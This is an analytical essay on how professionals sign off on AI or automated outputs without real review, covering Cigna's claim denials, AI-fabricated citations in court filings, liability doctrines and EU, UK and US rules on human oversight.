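Professionals can end up signing work without reviewing it even if nobody plans it. The system produces a finished draft or decision, so a reviewer can complete the job by changing nothing. Drafts take little effort to produce, so they pile up faster than anyone can read them. Disagreeing also takes more effort than clicking to approve, and sometimes requires paperwork. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, mentions agencies that require a written justification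 and a supervisor's approval before staff can override a risk score. The client then sees a professional's name and assumes that the professional exercised judgment.

### Denials by the batch

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary." A Cigna medical director, a company doctor who reviews claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations that saw internal Cigna records, reported that the same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

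Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis on each claim is on a list of those that justify the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, a medical director signs the denial. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

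When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it.

A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP (Physicians for a National Health Program), suggests how long a fuller review takes. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a request to approve expensive care in advance, and some medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. The 300,000 denials that take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, or nearly sixty doctors working full time for two months.

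Cigna had little financial reason to pay doctors to review these claims properly. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those denials would have cost nearly $3.6 million, more than the expected saving. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. It sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

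Cigna disputes much of this. Its public reply describes PxDx as simple code matching, without AI, used for about 50 low-cost procedures. It says the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it screens, savings go to employers and other clients, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a California lawsuit, Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

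This defence is partly reasonable, since a doctor could sensibly judge a rule once and apply it to fifty claims with the same mismatched codes. But that doctor would have reviewed only the rule, and van Terheyden received a doctor's letter about one particular blood test. The 94% figure doesn't support the defence either, because it describes claims that the software paid without a doctor.

No court has decided whether the reviews were adequate. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for benefits, but let some of them argue that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty and violated California's unfair competition law. According to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides had mostly finished exchanging documents by August 2026. They proposed that written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. The trial is currently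 scheduled for November 2027.

A similar lawsuit concerns UnitedHealth's predictive algorithm, nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the suit, which began in Minnesota in 2023, has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to turn over internal information. The 90% error rate often cited in posts about the case is based on denials that patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

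### Invented cases in court filings

Cigna's doctors worked in a system that others had designed for speed. Lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs usually have more control over how long they spend checking them, but some still file them unchecked.

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves and so had no intermediary, but Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

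Anyone can easily check whether a case exists by pasting its citation into CourtListener, a free database of court records, and seeing which case comes up. At a minute per citation, a brief with thirty citations would take half an hour. Checking that each case supports the argument means reading it, which at fifteen minutes per case would take seven and a half hours. A lawyer who did only the first check could honestly claim to have checked the citations and still have missed a case that contradicts the argument.

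Software can speed up the search for citation errors but doesn't complete it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested a GPT-5-based AI checker on excerpts from legal briefs containing citation errors. The checker found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It did worst on wrong page references, finding only 52.8% of them.

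Lawyers caught with fake citations often tell judges that they had no time to check, as Liu and colleagues document. This is a poor excuse for skipping the half-hour check, though a better one for not reading every case. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 US cases from 2023 to 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 or fewer lawyers, and half were solo practices. Pfefferkorn describes heavy caseloads and misplaced trust in colleagues, and notes that many of the lawyers did not know AI tools could invent cases. Small firms also dominate the American legal profession, so the 90% figure doesn't show that their lawyers are much more careless than others.

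#### Who finds the fakes

When the signer doesn't check the citations, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to, and they miss fake ones too. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers learned of the invented citations only after the court demanded an explanation. In another case, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court found the bad citations itself. The ABA Journal reports a third case in which neither the opposing lawyer nor the trial court noticed the bad citations.

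These readers had good reasons to look for mistakes. A saver with an AI-drafted retirement plan has no opponent who is paid to attack it. The long list of legal cases may therefore reflect how often lawyers' carelessness is discovered more than how careless lawyers are.

#### Are lawyers checking more?

The number of cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

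Some of the drop may be due to a delay in adding cases to the database. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives 2,102, so roughly 230 of the current total must be older cases that Charlotin added later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

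The models' citation accuracy has also been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may well do better.

Even if invented cases disappear, lawyers may be checking no more than before. A fake citation is unusually clear proof that nobody checked. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer who signs a brief with those flaws without reading it is much harder to catch.

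### A refund from Deloitte

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model.

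Anyone searching a library catalogue could have discovered in a minute or two that the book was invented, and the judgment was public. At two minutes each, checking a hundred references takes less than three and a half hours, which is little time for a contract of that size. Deloitte said little publicly about why nobody did it. One plausible reason is that several people work on such a report, and each can assume another has checked the footnotes.

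The department kept the report's recommendations, which may be sound. But a client pays a consultancy partly for assurance that someone has read the evidence, and the department got that assurance from an outsider who happened to know the field.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

If professionals sign without checking, a government might respond by requiring human review. Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that this oversight fails to catch errors and that the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt.

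| What the document asks for | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions by a machine alone | 20 | A token human is enough to comply |
| Human discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People tend to override it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and the usual aids don't reliably help |

The first objection is that a law restricting only "solely" automated decisions gives an agency an incentive to escape the restriction by hiring someone to approve the decisions without reviewing them. The other two rest on evidence about behaviour. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust the output more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

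Green's second conclusion, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, follows from the first. When people object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency replies that a human makes the final decision, and the objection loses its force. But if the human can't correct the algorithm, its decisions remain inaccurate or unfair.

Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested. The court worried about errors and due process, and relied on the judge's discretion to address both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court's worries still apply.

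Responsibility also moves down to whoever was closest to the decision. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the system.

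Williams finds something similar in New York, where the courts and bar associations ask in their official documents for error rates and independent tests of legal AI. Because no such rates or tests exist, the courts and associations prescribe training, checklists and careful review instead.

Green's evidence is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested next year, which a judge can't look up. A reader can check many errors in AI drafts against a source, as when a lawyer looks up whether a case exists, so the finding that people can't reliably oversee algorithms applies only partly to these drafts. Green acknowledges an exception even among predictive tools, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

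The legitimation argument does apply here, and it is the more important of the two for companies that sell AI with "human review." Green shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend their systems, but not how many of those systems they would have abandoned without it. *Loomis* comes closest to showing that oversight made the difference, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the tool. Green recommends that agencies publish evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

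### Caught errors leave no trace

A defender of human review can reply that all these stories are about failures. When a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, nobody writes an article. Charlotin himself told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a legal software company's guide, estimates a rate of one in 41,000 by dividing about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since the start of 2023. This understates the problem, because most of those court cases probably involved no AI-drafted filing. If a tenth did, the rate among them would be about one in 4,200. The count also includes only the fakes that somebody caught, as Clio acknowledges. AI drafting is growing. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints that Williams cites, the share a detector flagged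 as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

The reply is right that escaped errors can't show how often review works. But nominal review also goes unnoticed when the draft is correct. Suppose that 5% of AI drafts contain a fake citation and that courts or opponents expose half of the fakes that lawyers file. Twenty-five public cases could then come from 1,000 filings that nobody read, or from 10,000 filings whose reviewers caught nine out of ten fakes. We therefore can't tell from the number of public cases alone how carefully lawyers review AI drafts.

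This defence works less well for Cigna. The complaint against it is about how the doctors reviewed claims, so it would stand even if most of the denials were correct.

### Signs of a nominal review

Evidence about the process is therefore valuable, and a firm or regulator can often collect it without knowing which outputs were wrong.

| Sign | PxDx denials, as former employees describe them | AI-drafted court filings |
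|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds | Mostly up to the lawyer |
| Access to the facts | Doctors did not open the patient's file | Anyone can look up a citation for free |
| Power to refuse | Doctors could disagree, according to Cigna | Nearly complete |
| Cost of refusing | Fewer cases on a monthly scorecard | Hours of extra work |
| Changes and their accuracy | Not public | Usually invisible outside the firm |

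Review time is most informative when it is very short. If reading a file takes two minutes and the reviewer approves it in ten seconds, the reviewer didn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file carefully, because attention wanders.

A reviewer who sees only what the AI saw, or only its conclusion, can check whether the output is consistent but not whether it is true. For example, a doctor given only two codes and a coverage policy can confirm that the codes don't match, but can't discover that the patient had bone pain and a good reason for the test.

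A reviewer's formal power to refuse is weak evidence of oversight unless we know what happens to reviewers who use it. A regulator could ask when a reviewer last blocked an output, how much longer that took than approving it, and whether it counted against the reviewer's productivity. If nobody can remember a refusal, either the system is excellent or reviewers can't refuse in practice.

The rate of changes is the most tempting sign because software records it automatically. According to Green, some European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning that the decision is really automated. It is a reason to investigate, but a low rate alone proves nothing. Consider two reviewers who each handle 10,000 outputs and change 100 of them:

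| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 10 | 0 |
| Errors that reach clients | 20 | 900 |

Two reviewers each change 1% of the work they see. The first catches 90% of a very good system's errors, while the second misses 90% of a poor system's errors. Someone who checked only the changes would prefer the second reviewer, because none of that reviewer's changes made the work worse.

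Requiring more changes would make the first reviewer worse. If a rule demanded changes to 5% of outputs, that reviewer would have to alter 500, including at least 400 that were already correct. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to check a sample of the outputs they left unchanged, or plant errors and see which ones each reviewer finds.

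## Who answers when an error gets through

A client harmed by an error that a reviewer missed may seek compensation from the professional who signed the output, the firm that sold the service, or the company that developed the AI. Few countries have special rules for dividing the loss among the three, and courts mostly apply older law on negligence and defective products. That law developed for cases where a person made a bad decision or a machine broke, and an AI error that a professional approved has elements of both.

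### One wrong answer about two drugs

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT reported no interaction. In fact, an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil in the body, and the patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously low. The test dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well get this question right. But suppose a hospital's AI tool makes the same mistake in a draft reply to a patient, a doctor approves the reply, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Under US law, the patient could sue three parties:

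| Whom the patient sues | What the patient usually has to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | A reasonably careful doctor would have caught the mistake | Other careful doctors would have trusted the tool too |
| The hospital | Its doctor was negligent, or the hospital chose or ran the tool carelessly | The doctor was not an employee, or the tool was a sensible choice |
| The developer | The tool had a defect or lacked an adequate warning | Software is not a product, or the doctor had the final say |

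The claim against the doctor looks strong because Etkin and Joralemon think any prescriber would recognise this danger. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only makes suggestions.

If the error is subtler, the patient might lose the claim against the professional. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a "legal fiction" that AI systems only ever advise, because clinicians are unlikely to notice most of the systems' errors in daily practice. If even senior doctors miss an error, a patient will struggle to prove that missing it was negligent. The claim against the professional is therefore weakest when the error is hardest to catch, and the patient then depends on a claim against the developer or the hospital.

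David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Medical Economics in 2025 that early AI cases will probably resemble medical device lawsuits, in which patients mostly sue the manufacturer. Simon expects doctors to face claims when the device worked properly but their use of it departed from the standard of care. Developers may argue that software isn't a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about its design, despite the company's terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that ruling.

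A saver has fewer legal options than a patient. An error in a retirement plan loses the client only money, and US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for pension losses. *Beyond Automation* (2026) says that the directive's practical effect will depend on how each country implements it.

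The saver would therefore usually have to claim against the adviser or the adviser's firm. Financial-services lawyers writing on Mondaq expect regulators and the public to hold firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they use, although knowledge of these systems is typically scattered across departments. Australia's privacy regulator tells firms to make a human user responsible for verifying the output and able to overturn decisions, according to *Advisers warned on outsourcing investment decisions to AI* (Dew, 2024). The regulator also warns that an AI system may be unsuitable for helping with decisions if the firm can't understand or explain how the system behaves.

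### When a warning to the doctor is enough

US drug law has dealt with a similar chain for decades. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that makes a prescription drug usually has to warn only the doctor of its risks. The doctor, who knows the patient, is expected to weigh those risks and explain them. If the company gave the doctor an adequate warning, the patient can't sue it for failing to warn patients directly, even if the doctor never mentioned the risk. The patient's claim is then against the doctor, for malpractice or for failing to obtain informed consent.

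In the Paxlovid example, the prescribing information already warns doctors about verapamil, so the patient probably has no failure-to-warn claim against the drug's maker. The doctrine would not protect the maker if it had sold a contaminated batch.

Patients can also claim that the warning to the doctor was too weak. In 2024, California's Supreme Court gave them a new way to win such cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest*. A patient can now win by showing that the doctor would have passed a stronger warning on to the patient and that a reasonable patient would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have recommended it.

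The doctrine also requires an intermediary who weighs the risks for the individual patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave an oral polio vaccine to a baby, who then developed polio. The manufacturer had put a warning in the package, but nobody passed it on to the parents. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached them, because no doctor had weighed the risks for that child. The nurse was an intermediary between the company and the family, but was there to give the vaccine to everyone who came.

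A doctor who approves AI drafts without reading them is in some ways closer to that nurse than to a prescribing physician. But courts have generally looked at whether the setting called for individual judgement rather than how carefully a particular doctor exercised it. A developer could therefore argue that the doctor's role was enough, even if the review was nominal.

### Should the doctrine protect AI developers?

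Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may protect a developer whose tool supports a clinician, for instance by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records. If a chatbot advises patients directly, there is no intermediary and the protection does not apply.

There is a good case for extending the learned intermediary doctrine to AI tools whose output reaches patients through a clinician. The developer has never met the patient and may not know that the patient takes verapamil, but the doctor can find out. Protection would also give developers a reason to sell through doctors instead of directly to the public. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) explains that the doctrine assumes doctors have specialised knowledge and a direct relationship with the patient, and both still hold when the doctor uses AI.

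Winston & Strawn also argue that the defence has a stronger case when the doctor and the AI recommend the same thing. This would be true if the doctor had reached a conclusion first. A doctor who read the AI's answer before forming an opinion may simply have accepted it, so their agreement shows little about whether the recommendation was sound.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) makes the main argument against extending the doctrine. A drug company can rely on the doctor because the doctor's training makes them better at judging what a risk means for the patient. But if a language model generates a convincing but false chain of evidence, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to detect it.

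The two kinds of warning also differ in how useful they are. A doctor who reads "Do not combine with verapamil" knows which patients are at risk. "This tool can make mistakes" applies equally to every draft, so if two of the forty drafts a doctor reads today are wrong, the doctor has to check all forty to find them. A developer could give a more useful warning, such as that the tool's input omits medicines bought without a prescription. It seems fair to protect developers who give warnings a doctor can act on, but much less fair to protect those who rely on a general disclaimer.

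*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023), a review, describes a proposal by Michael Abràmoff and co-authors to divide liability according to what the tool does. Developers would be liable for harm from autonomous AI that the doctor used as instructed, and clinicians would remain liable for assistive AI whose output they can evaluate independently. It is hard to decide when a clinician can evaluate the output independently. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the planted errors in patient messages had everything they needed to evaluate the drafts, so a court might consider them capable of it.

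A single product can also leave some decisions to a doctor and make others itself. *Shifting Liability*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the example of software that picks out normal scans so that no doctor has to look at them. The software makes the final decision on those scans, so its developer could lose the learned intermediary defence.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

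Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

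The French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors, the system's feedback, and the pilots' training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules.

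Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display wrongly indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and because months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents.

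Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. The paper also deals with public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. In another of its cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

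The driver and the pilots were also at fault. A moral crumple zone exists whenever an operator takes more of the blame than their control over the outcome justifies, even if they were partly at fault.

By that standard, the label doesn't fit the lawyers who filed invented cases, since they chose the tool and could have looked up the citations. It fits much better for a claims reviewer whose employer chose the system, set the quota and withheld the patient's file. The EDPS likewise warns that putting a person into the process should not deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

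### What counts as human involvement

Several laws now specify the kind of human involvement they require. Some require only a suitable person, some a procedure, and some a result.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | A person who has a real influence on the decision | In force, with changes to the GDPR under negotiation |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | A procedure: a design that lets a person oversee the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
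| UK data protection law | A person with "meaningful" involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| The FDA's condition for exempt software | A procedure: a way for the clinician to check the basis of the advice | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| New York's model court rule | A procedure (careful review) and one result (no invented material) | Available since June 2026, optional for judges |

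None of the five asks what share of the AI's errors the person catches.

#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to leave the loophole Green objected to, where an organisation avoids the rule by having a token human approve everything.

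In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that supply automated scores to leave responsibility with the companies that use them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

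In the ruling, the Court looked at what actually influences a decision, regardless of who signs it. A European insurer whose doctors denied claims as fast as ProPublica reported Cigna's doctors did would find it hard to argue that its doctors had made the decisions. But the Court gave no figure for "strongly," and frequent agreement with a score doesn't by itself prove blind deference. The EDPS suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system that only makes recommendations, the organisation should, as a precaution, treat the system as if it made the decisions on its own.

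The European Commission has proposed a reform that could change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the reform would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the reform. The current Article 22 remains law until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a final text.

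#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design a "high-risk" system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

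These are sensible conditions for a good review, but an organisation could meet all of them and still have overseers who miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for making developers mainly responsible for encouraging awareness of automation bias, when the bias also depends on where and how people use the system. It also doubts that regulators can easily enforce a duty of awareness. Article 15 does require developers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, so an organisation will have some idea of how often the AI is wrong (q), but not of how often its reviewers notice (d).

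These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in writing the technical standards that developers need as part of the reason. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready.

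Credit scoring counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Investment advice isn't on the list of sensitive areas, so Article 14 won't normally apply to an adviser who edits an AI-drafted retirement plan, even after 2028.

#### Britain, the FDA and New York

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so having someone click to approve it doesn't change its status. The Act doesn't define "meaningful," though ministers can issue regulations on what qualifies. It also lets firms automate more decisions openly, as long as those decisions don't rely on sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. This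 may reduce nominal review, since a firm has less reason to hire someone to approve decisions it can lawfully automate. But more clients get a decision with no human involved unless they ask for one.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on it. For exempt software, the clinician's opportunity to check a recommendation replaces the FDA's check of whether the software is safe and effective.

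The legal test is only whether the doctor could review the basis for a recommendation, not whether doctors do. In Hussain and colleagues' cancer experiment, many physicians moved towards the model's recommendation without first reviewing its basis. Etkin and Joralemon note that the FDA assumes a supervised clinical setting in its revised guidance, so the guidance doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients on their own.

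New York's model court rule is the only one of the five that requires a specific result. A lawyer must "carefully review" an AI-assisted filing, which is a procedure, and must "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The second duty is easier to enforce, because a judge can look up a case but can't see how carefully someone read a brief. However, that duty doesn't cover misreadings or omissions of real cases.

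### How careful is careful?

The lack of error rates that Williams found in New York also makes careful review harder, because lawyers can't tell where to focus without knowing how often and how badly a tool fails, and how easy its errors are to detect. The American Bar Association's guidance allows less checking when earlier tests give a "reasonable basis" for relying on a tool, but New York's state bar concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. In one study that Williams cites, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. That range doesn't tell a lawyer whether the next error will be an invented quotation, which is easy to check, or a misread precedent, which is harder to check.

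A firm can require careful review and still not get it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to independently verify AI output. One of its lawyers filed documents with invented material anyway, and the court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. Williams argues that the policy lacked guidance on how much verification the tool and the task required. That gap would better explain a missed nuance than invented material, which any citation check should have exposed.

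The lack of published evidence on AI tools' reliability hurts some people more than others. New York's rule also covers people who represent themselves, and they must make the same certification and face the same possible sanctions as a lawyer with a research database. Bar committees tell legal aid organisations to track their own error rates, and at least one judge has tested an AI tool's reliability while deciding a case, although somebody could do this work once and publish the results.

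Lawyers have long signed work by junior colleagues without published error rates. But a partner who has read an associate's drafts for five years knows where that associate tends to make mistakes and can ask how they reached a conclusion. An AI model can change without notice, so experience with last year's tool is a poor guide to this year's. Williams points out that a model's performance may be unstable even within one named version.

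For more than a decade, courts have allowed lawyers to use document-sorting software based on its measured error rates. Williams credits computer scientists with working with lawyers to develop the methods for measuring those rates. Legal drafts are harder to measure, but someone could at least publish how often each tool invents a citation or misquotes a source. Courts can ask for those figures before anyone has a complete theory of legal quality.

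### Should the professional pay?

A client advised by a licensed professional knows who gave the advice and can complain to a professional body without hiring a lawyer. A regulator can take away the professional's licence, and an insurer can pay the client's claim. A chatbot may lack these protections. Liability also gives the professional a reason to check the AI's output, since a reviewer who bears little of the client's loss may gain by skipping the check.

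People who use a chatbot directly sometimes have a remedy. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In medicine, a patient who uses a chatbot directly might even have a clearer claim against the developer than a patient whose doctor used the same model, because the developer can't point to a learned intermediary. A doctor's sign-off could therefore allow the patient to sue the doctor but prevent a claim against the developer, which has more money.

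Holding the professional liable for an error works only if the professional can do something about it. Suppose 5,000 doctors each approve 2,000 AI-drafted messages a year, and checking each one for drug interactions takes 30 seconds. That is about 83,000 hours a year, or $12.5 million if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour. Suppose the developer could instead connect the tool to a reliable database of drug interactions for $1 million. These figures are invented, but fixing a problem once will often be cheaper than checking for it ten million times. If only the doctors are liable, the developer has little reason to spend the $1 million unless hospitals insist on it.

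Only the doctor can find out some facts. No database helps if, for example, the patient takes verapamil from an old prescription that isn't in the hospital's records. It would make sense to hold the developer responsible for errors that repeat across many clients, and the professional responsible for errors that someone who knows the client should notice. Many errors are a mixture of both, so courts would have to divide the responsibility, as they already do in other cases with several defendants.

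A doctor who follows wrong AI advice may be negligent, and as AI improves, so may a doctor who ignores its advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges* warns that this could push doctors to defer to the machine against their own judgement. If courts treated agreement with the AI as the safe choice, doctors would overrule correct advice less often, but they would also catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Doctors may even have to answer for AI advice they never saw. Etkin and Joralemon argue that a careful doctor may soon have to ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot about their medicines, because some will have stopped taking a drug on its advice. Patients often don't volunteer this information. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Asking is reasonable and takes a few seconds, but it also makes doctors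 responsible for a product they neither chose nor used.

Putting most of the liability on the firm avoids several of these problems. The hospital or advice firm chooses the tool, sets the number of files per day and can see patterns across thousands of cases. It can also demand in its contract that the developer cover part of the losses, which an individual doctor cannot do. Professional bodies could still discipline someone who signed without reading. But a small practice has less bargaining power, and an adviser who works alone is both the firm and the professional.

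Some clients would still get nothing, because nobody was negligent and no court found a defect. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation* therefore argues that AI is a reason to compensate injured patients without asking who was to blame. New Zealand already does this for many medical injuries. Such a scheme would pay the verapamil patient whether the mistake came from the model, the hospital's records or the doctor's haste. But if the money comes from a general fund, the developer, hospital and doctor lose nothing by repeating the mistake. The scheme would then have to charge careless developers and hospitals more, which would still require finding out where the error came from.

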